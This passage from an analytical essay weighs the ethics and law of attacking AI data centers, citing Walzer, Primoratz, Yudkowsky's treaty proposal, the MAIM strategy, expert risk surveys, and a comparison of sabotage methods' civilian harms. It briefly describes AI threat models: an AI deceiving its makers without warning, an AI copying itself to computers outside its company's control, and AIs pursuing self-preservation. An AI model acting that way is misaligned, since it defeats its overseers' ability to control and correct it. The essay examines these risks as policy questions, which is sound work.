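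Some critics read this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on the unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

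His target is a building, perhaps one still under construction. He doesn't discuss the builders, the technicians or anyone else who might use the computers, but he acknowledges that enforcing a treaty can kill people, through sanctions that starve families or through war. He also thinks threatening such things is not very different morally from doing them. If he is right, an alliance can't excuse threatening a forbidden target by saying it never expects to carry out the threat.

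Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force from private violence. He opposes many zoning rules, for example, but doesn't think anyone may shoot a city councilor for enforcing them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he applies this distinction to AI. A treaty would put the chips used to train and run large AIs in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. The force behind it would be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided," unlike an individual's outburst of violence.

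Predictable rules protect people because a government that knows what will trigger an attack can avoid one. But a strike can be lawful in Yudkowsky's sense and still hit a target that the law of armed conflict protects. A country that signs the treaty might consent in advance to the destruction of illegal data centers on its territory, but the technicians working in them have not consented, and neither has a country that refused to sign. Yudkowsky says that lawful force isn't always right and unlawful force isn't always wrong, so he could reply that the danger of extinction matters more than the ordinary rules.

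### A recommendation to hold an exercise

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* in 2026. The paper considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent. Its summary recommends that American policymakers run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against Chinese AGI development.

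This proposal is to rehearse a decision, not to attack anything, and the summary doesn't list people or data centers as targets. An exercise could help civilians if the players had to find out who used a building before deciding to bomb it.

CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets it first, and creating diplomatic channels with China that cover AI. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up further talks. As long as those talks have a reasonable chance of reducing the danger, it would be hard to show that an attack was necessary.

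The summary adds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. A government that bombed a data center to prevent domination would therefore be relying on predictions that its rival could build AGI and could use it to dominate.

### Whether a strike would stop the project

Force can't be necessary if it can't achieve its purpose, however grave the danger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that attacks on AI projects would succeed reliably. A company can rebuild a data center or move its training to another one. It might also spread the training over many sites or put it underground. If rivals can steal one another's models, perhaps no country will ever gain the large lead that was supposed to justify an attack.

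Defenders of MAIM can answer that this would be difficult in practice. Delaney notes in his review that AI computing is currently very centralized and would take a great deal of time and money to protect. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, building a large data center deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one. That delay might give a rival time to catch up.

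A strike on one enormous cluster might therefore buy some time today, but it would buy less if companies learned to train across many smaller sites. Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three probabilities:

- 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence;
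- 60 percent that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months;
- 60 percent that the United States would back down.

The result depends on both what would work and what governments would dare to do, so it isn't an estimate of a strike's chance of success.

If bombing a single remote cluster isn't enough, the attacker may decide to strike more sites, and the plan could grow into the large-scale attack at the top of the ladder. The additional sites would probably include more ordinary commercial data centers, with more civilian users. The attacker would have to justify striking each site separately, and the failure of the first strike would be a reason to doubt the later strikes.

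### Whom each method would harm

The methods in the table range from refusing to sell chips to bombing a working data center. A method's severity is only a rough guide to how many civilians it would harm.

| Method | Who would bear the harm | Likely effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Chip companies, and foreign customers who pay more or go without | Slow, and little effect on chips already delivered |
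| Stealing a copy of the model | The company that made it | Narrows its lead but doesn't stop it |
| Secretly spoiling a training run | The company, and possibly people who later rely on a faulty model | Delay, if nobody notices the problem early |
| Cutting off power | The data center's users and anyone else on the same supply | A pause, unless equipment is damaged |
| Destroying an unfinished site | Builders and guards | Delay until the company rebuilds or finds other chips |
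| Destroying a working site after a warning | Mostly users, if the staff leave in time | Loss of the chips, but probably not of the model |
| Destroying a working site without warning | Users, staff and perhaps neighbors | Loss of the chips, and of any work stored only there |

Export controls are the mildest method because they withhold something the rival usually has no right to demand. But a milder method rules out a harsher one only if the milder one would achieve the same end. Controls that take three years to slow a project are not an alternative for a government that has good evidence that a disaster will happen in six months.

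Stealing a model may suit a government that fears domination, but it would be an odd choice for one that fears nobody can control the model, because that government would then have a copy too.

A hidden fault introduced by secret sabotage can survive a model's training. If the company failed to notice the fault and sold the model to hospitals, patients could suffer, even though the sabotage had apparently hurt nobody. Tampering with training might also make the model less predictable, which gives a government that fears losing control of AI another reason for caution.

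Cutting a data center's power can do much more harm than it sounds. If a power plant serves only the data center, disabling it harms civilians about as much as disabling the data center itself. If the plant also serves a city, disabling it may cut power to water pumps and hospitals, as the bombing of Iraq's grid did in 1991. The company can resume training from the last saved copy of the model when the power returns.

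An unfinished data center has no users, so destroying it after the workers have gone home might physically harm no one. That is the strongest point in favor of the Osirak comparison. But the earlier a government strikes, the more time it would have had to try other means, and the less anyone can know about what the site would have been used for. If the government waits for better evidence, thousands of businesses may be using the data center by then.

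An attacker who skips the warning that the law normally requires will usually argue that giving it would have made the attack fail. Whether a warning would defeat an attack on a data center depends on what the attacker wants to destroy. With a day's notice, a company can copy its model elsewhere, but it can't move tens of thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats chips as the scarce input and says that data centers above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. If both claims are right, an attacker who wants to destroy the chips would lose little by warning the staff and would have a poor excuse for not doing so.

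A warning before a strike would also give hospitals time to switch to their backups, if they had any. A general threat to bomb rogue data centers, like the one Yudkowsky proposes, alerts governments that a strike is possible, but hospitals and technicians would not know when to switch systems or leave the building.

The defender's choices affect which methods an attacker can use. Delaney points out that people who favor MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use a cyberattack instead of a missile. Walzer's merchant sailors similarly lost their protection when submarines could no longer stop their ships without sinking them. Few companies will leave their models open to thieves for this reason, and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses. Even a cyberattack might lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American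 nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

### When nobody dies but services stop

The principle of discrimination restricts what an attacker may aim at, and it protects civilian objects as well as people, so sabotage can violate it without killing anyone, as burning down an empty school does.

Suppose a state at war uses malicious software to disable the enemy army's programs in a shared data center, and a payment service goes down too. The attack targeted a military objective, so the lost payments are incidental harm and raise a question of proportionality. If the state instead wrecks the servers of a company training a general model for the public, it has attacked a civilian object, even if every other customer's service keeps running.

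The legal position is less clear if the software stops the training without damaging any equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as an attack, and if it doesn't, the ban on attacking civilian objects may not cover it. In peacetime, the operation could still violate the other country's sovereignty or its criminal law. Morally, it is much easier to defend than bombing because it interferes only with the activity the attacker fears.

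That advantage disappears if the sabotage works by making civilians suffer. A state might shut down a cloud company's payment and delivery services, hoping that angry customers would force the company to abandon its AI project. Even if nobody died, the customers' hardship would be the means of success, not a side effect.

Cyber operations can also harm civilians less than bombing when the target is a real military objective. Just Security explains that, on the Red Cross view, an attacker must consider whether it could cut off the army's access to its data, or disable particular servers, instead of bombing the building. The attacker must choose that option if it is feasible and would give the same advantage. On the American and Israeli view, civilian servers inside the target would not create this duty, though the people inside would.

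### The duty to keep military and civilian computing apart

The defending state must also take "passive precautions", the legal term for steps to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. One reason, Dahl explains, is that when civilian and military objects are mixed together, even an attacker who wants to obey the law may be unable to tell them apart. Buzatu makes a similar point about the cloud, where sharing between civilian and military users makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and the harm from an attack harder to contain.

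Under Additional Protocol I, states should also avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The drafters were thinking of tanks and soldiers, but McKenzie and Massingham argue in *Taking care* that the wording does not exclude a crowded computer network. They say the simplest way to comply is to keep military and civilian systems entirely separate.

Keeping military data in separate data centers can protect civilians. According to Just Security, North Korean attacks on South Korea's dedicated defense data center in 2017 did not affect civilian data or services. But a state has to separate military from civilian data only where feasible, and it may consider the success of its military operations when judging what is feasible. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips that its own data centers could not provide. A wealthy state that could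 build a dedicated data center in two years has a weaker excuse for relying on commercial ones than a state facing imminent invasion.

These decisions have to be made early, because there won't be time to build a new data center once fighting starts. The ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) urges states to consider civilians when planning, before any conflict, where to put military objectives. Klonowska and Schmitt applied the same idea to data centers in October.

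Deciding where to put data centers is harder than the advice about remote areas suggests. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* considers a future in which much of a country's economic activity depends on a few dozen enormous campuses. Putting such a campus in a desert protects people from the explosion but leaves millions depending on one site. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out geographically, which protects users better but may put more buildings near people's homes. A government could combine the two approaches by training models at remote sites and running essential services from several smaller sites with backups.

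### Whether a mixed site is an unlawful shield

A state might mix military and civilian computing in the hope that the enemy will not bomb a building that hospitals need. Additional Protocol I forbids using the presence of civilians to shield military objectives from attack. A state generally breaks this rule only if it intends to deter attacks. An army that rents commercial servers because they are cheap isn't using human shields, though it may be neglecting its duty to take precautions.

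Even deliberately using a hospital's records to deter an attack fits the rule awkwardly, because the rule is about the presence of civilians and the patients are somewhere else. The technicians are present, but they may not be the people whose deaths the enemy is reluctant to cause. The Protocol separately forbids using medical units as shields. That ban might cover a hospital's own server room, but it is harder to apply to a few racks the hospital rents in a commercial data center.

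Even if a state uses civilians as shields, the Protocol expressly preserves the attacker's duties to them, so the attacker must still count the expected harm to the patients.

None of these rules was written for a civilian AI project. A hall that trains a general model for the public isn't ordinarily a military objective, so the duty to keep military objectives away from civilians doesn't require the company to keep hospital records out of it. A government that expects a rival to attack the hall still has a good moral reason to move the records. But moving them would also make the hall easier to bomb without harming anyone else. Supporters of MAIM would welcome that, since they want AI projects to remain vulnerable. A government that wants to win the race has an incentive to leave the records there to discourage an attack. If it does so for that reason, it is using the patients as a shield,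 even though this doesn't meet the legal definition.

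## Whether a threat to all humanity overrides civilian immunity

A government could accept that AI researchers and data center users have civilian immunity and still claim that it may kill some of them. It would argue that an uncontrollable AI might kill everyone, and that a rule meant to protect civilians can't require it to let all of them die. The government would be claiming that the stakes are high enough to override the victims' rights, even if the victims have done nothing to lose them.

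The argument that a threat to all humanity overrides civilian immunity fits the fear of losing control of AI better than the fear of a rival gaining superintelligence. Life under a hostile government with superintelligence might be terrible, but humanity would not go extinct unless that government meant to exterminate people.

### Supreme emergency

Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Churchill and limited it to dangers that are both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, much worse than an ordinary defeat. Even then, a government may not attack innocent people while it has other ways of fighting and winning. Walzer rejects the idea that a country may break more rules the more just its cause is, because soldiers who merely believe their cause is just would use it too.

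Walzer's main example is Britain between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. Of the planes that reached their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point, so they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city. Walzer thinks Britain was justified in bombing cities during those two years because the bombing, though certainly a crime, might prevent the immeasurable evil of a Nazi victory. He also thinks the people it killed still had their rights, so the leaders who ordered it had to accept the guilt. The campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. The large majority of these civilians died after the emergency had passed, and Walzer condemns those later killings.

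Walzer also thinks Churchill declared an emergency too early. In April 1940, before the main fighting in the west had begun, Britain mined the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. He calls this expediency, because Britain was hoping to win quickly, not to avoid defeat. A preventive strike on an AI project could easily repeat that mistake, since the attacker would act before anyone knew whether there was an emergency.

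Extinction clearly meets the condition of gravity. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, quotes a later essay in which Walzer calls the end of a whole community the greatest loss we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself." Primoratz defends a narrower exception, which covers only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. A government that feared only the loss of its independence could not use it. He also rejects Walzer's wager, which he thinks gives too little weight to the victims. He requires an attacker to have very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will work and that nothing else will.

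Brian Orend thinks an emergency can excuse killing civilians but never justify it. He compares a threatened country to a terrified person who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that governments make these decisions in committees, which would remove anyone who was panicking. A strike on a foreign data center would probably take weeks or months to plan, so its planners could hardly use panic as an excuse.

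### Thresholds and lesser evils

Threshold deontology is a more general version of the same idea. It holds that moral rules, such as the ban on killing innocent people, apply until following them would have sufficiently bad consequences. Past that threshold, the right act depends on the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a threshold that forbids torturing one innocent person to save two lives but allows it if it would save a thousand. Some versions have a fixed threshold, and others raise it for more serious wrongs. If deliberate killing is worse than killing as a side effect, the second kind of threshold would be higher for assassinating researchers than for a raid that killed the same number of bystanders.

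Critics ask why the threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900. They also point out that a threshold can give people a reason to endanger others. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save 1,000 people but not to save 999. If 999 people are in danger, someone could put one more person in danger with them, which would make it permissible to do the killing that saves them all.

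A defender can reply that extinction is so far beyond any reasonable threshold that we don't need to know exactly where the threshold is. This reply works if extinction is certain. If it is only possible, the defender has to say whether the threshold applies to the number of people who might die or to that number multiplied by the probability. The first would allow killing to prevent a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. The second requires estimating the probability.

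Absolutists avoid the problem by denying that there is a threshold. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish, but few people can accept this when the world might actually end.

The third form of the argument is the lesser-evil justification, which McMahan distinguishes from one based on liability. If fifty villains attack you, you may kill them all when necessary, because each is liable. If you kill bystanders, the harm you prevent must be significantly greater than the combined harm to them. Even when the killing is justified, it wrongs the bystanders, and you may owe compensation.

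Bazargan-Forward argues in *Compensation and Necessity in War* that a military strike can become impermissible afterward if the attacker fails to compensate its innocent victims. *Compensating beneficiaries* argues that people may be owed compensation for such harm even if the action benefited them overall. So if a strike prevented extinction, an injured technician might have a claim against the government that saved her life. Compensation for those killed could go only to their families. A government that denies carrying out the attack, as states have often done after killing scientists, would find it hard to pay anyone.

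### 240 deaths against 8 billion

Suppose a strike would kill 240 people and that extinction would kill 8 billion. The strike saves as many lives as it costs, in expectation, if it reduces the probability of extinction by

240 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000003,

or 3 in 100 million. A risk of 10 percent would have to fall only to 9.999997 percent. The bar is lower still if we count people who would never be born. If there would be 10,000 times as many of them as there are people alive today, the required reduction is about 3 in a trillion.

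Almost any attack could pass this test. Destroying a city of 800,000 people would save as many lives in expectation as it took if it reduced the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. Killing researchers' children could pass if it frightened a few parents into resigning. Killing people who campaign for AI safety could also pass if someone thought their proposals might backfire. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, so two governments could use the same arithmetic to justify attacks with opposite aims.

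Giving the victims more weight doesn't solve the problem, because even if the benefit had to be 1,000 times the harm, the required reduction in risk would be only 3 in 100,000. Walzer's and Primoratz's conditions on the attacker's evidence are more restrictive. Walzer would have leaders study the case closely, take the best advice available and look for alternatives. Primoratz is stricter and demands very strong reasons.

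Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a strike has a 20 percent chance of preventing it. The strike would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, saving 160 million lives in expectation. But the 240 people would have a 98 percent chance of dying for nothing, 90 percent because no disaster was coming and 8 percent because the strike would fail to prevent it. Primoratz's condition rules out the strike even though it would save far more lives in expectation than it would take.

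A defender of the strike can fairly say that we take precautions against unlikely disasters all the time, and that a 2 percent chance of saving everyone is worth a great deal. But we usually bear most of the burden of our precautions ourselves, and this one kills other people. Luban's warning about preventive attacks also applies, because nobody could check the estimate after the strike.

### How far apart the estimates are

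In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post had more than 110 million views, and many people learned that AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or much more.

These estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to an audience at Harvard, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the original question to 241 AI models. An earlier project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people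 who disagreed about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts about a different outcome, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years.

| Group | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
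| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| Concerned experts in the 22-person project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptics in the same project | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Median 2% |
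| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | Median 10% |

The Harvard audience was probably more worried than most people, since its members chose to attend an event about AI risk. The language models agree much more closely than human experts do, but they were trained on much of the same human writing, so their answers are not 241 independent judgments. Some of the disagreement among experts may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Only 21 percent of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs will tend to pursue common subgoals such as self-preservation. But people who already find the danger convincing may also be more likely to study it.

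The break-even test makes this disagreement almost irrelevant. If we treat the skeptics' 0.12 percent as a risk of extinction, a strike that kills 240 people has to reduce that risk by only one part in 40,000 to break even. A test that yields the same result for the most skeptical and the most alarmed forecasters is probably too weak. If a government could act only when disaster was more likely than not, the disagreement would matter a great deal, and most of the estimates in the table would rule out a strike.

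None of these estimates shows how much a strike would reduce the risk. The closest are the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress. They do not show that slowing AI by force would reduce the risk by 8 percentage points, because the panel was not asked about force. A world in which AI advances slowly because research is difficult may be much safer than one in which it advances slowly because governments are bombing each other's data centers.

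### No agreed sign that the danger is near

There is no agreed sign that an AI project is about to become uncontrollable, whereas in 1940 everyone could see that Germany had conquered France. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, waiting would give governments better evidence and other options.

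The defender's best reply, the last-window argument, is that an AI capable of deceiving its makers might give no warning, so the last chance to stop it could come while everything still looked normal.

This is a serious point, but it also removes the limit that kept Walzer's exception short. If the danger might always be near, the emergency could last indefinitely. Even against a visible enemy, Britain kept bombing cities for almost three years after Walzer thinks its emergency ended. The scientists who urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that Germany had made little progress, but the American program continued, and the United States used its bombs on Japan.

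A defender of overriding civilian immunity could name the warning signs in advance, such as an AI copying itself to computers its company doesn't control, and end the permission to strike if they turned out to be false alarms. Experts would first have to agree on the signs.

### A wider war or a hidden project

The calculation with 240 deaths also leaves out what the other side might do. Suppose the strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people. That adds 100,000 expected deaths, and the strike would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 80,000 to break even.

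A defender of the strike can accept this figure and still favor it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, far more than would die in the war. Yudkowsky accepts the danger of retaliation by a nuclear power for this kind of reason. The risk of war therefore weakens the case for a strike but doesn't defeat it if the benefit is that large.

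A bigger problem is that a strike could increase the risk of extinction. A government whose data center has been bombed might take over its AI companies, hide the work and drop safety checks to make up for lost time. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the strike lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and a 40 percent chance that it drives the project into hiding and raises the risk by 2 points. On average the risk rises by 0.2 points, or 16 million expected deaths. A defender of the strike can dispute these invented figures, or argue that a secret project would be smaller and slower. Either way, the number of lives at stake no longer favors the strike, because it increases the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of success.

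### Who may declare an emergency

C. A. J. Coady criticizes Walzer for allowing states to kill civilians to save their political communities while denying this exception to other groups. Primoratz reports Coady's argument that if states have the exception, it is unclear why a revolutionary movement, a huge corporation or a desperate individual should not. But extending it to them would make it less rare, and it seemed acceptable because it was rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have it.

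*Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer's exception as "tightly cabined." Primoratz agrees with Coady that any exception open to states should also be open to stateless peoples, but he would keep it rare by limiting it to cases where a people is threatened with destruction.

A threat to all humanity makes Coady's objection harder to answer, because everyone belongs to the threatened group. The best reply is that anyone who claims the exception must also meet Primoratz's condition on evidence. A private person who attacks a researcher can't meet that condition, because the company and its rivals would continue their work. A government that can use diplomacy and restrict chip exports has more alternatives to try first, so it would rarely meet the condition either.

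Stephen Nathanson warns that people tend to see any serious danger as a supreme emergency, as many Americans did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He would therefore keep the ban on attacking civilians absolute. Primoratz answers that we could hardly tell a people facing extermination to accept it because others might later misuse an exception to the ban. His answer is persuasive when extermination is plainly coming. With AI, a false alarm is one of the most likely ways for the exception to be misused, so Nathanson's warning is stronger.

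Rivals could make the same claim about each other. Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether a society's enemies could also invoke the idea. The United States might declare an emergency over a Chinese project while China declared one over an American project. A defender of the idea can reply that this is no objection if both projects really would kill everyone, because both governments would then be right and would have the same reason to stop their projects.

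In that case, however, each government could begin with its own companies. Walzer makes a similar point about Hiroshima. American leaders said the atomic bombs prevented a much bloodier invasion, but they had planned that invasion themselves and needed it only because they insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer summarizes their argument as "if we don't do x, we will do y." A government that bombs a foreign AI project while racing to build the same thing is in much the same position. In a national security survey reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. People who think the danger has passed that threshold have a reason to slow their own country's work long before they have a reason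 to kill anyone abroad.

### What the law allows

The law of armed conflict contains no exception for supreme emergencies. Its proportionality rule counts only concrete military advantage. Preventing an AI accident isn't a military advantage, so the 8 billion lives it might save can't be weighed against harm to civilians.

Additional Protocol I has no emergency exception to its ban on attacking civilians, although it has such exceptions to some of its other rules. For example, a state resisting an invasion may destroy food supplies on territory it controls if military necessity requires it.

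The International Court of Justice came closest to recognizing an emergency exception in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It could not decide whether using them would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. But the court also said in that opinion that states must never make civilians the object of attack.

A leader who believed that only an unlawful strike could save humanity would have to accept that a court might convict her for ordering it. If the strike succeeded and no disaster followed, she might never be able to prove that one had been coming.
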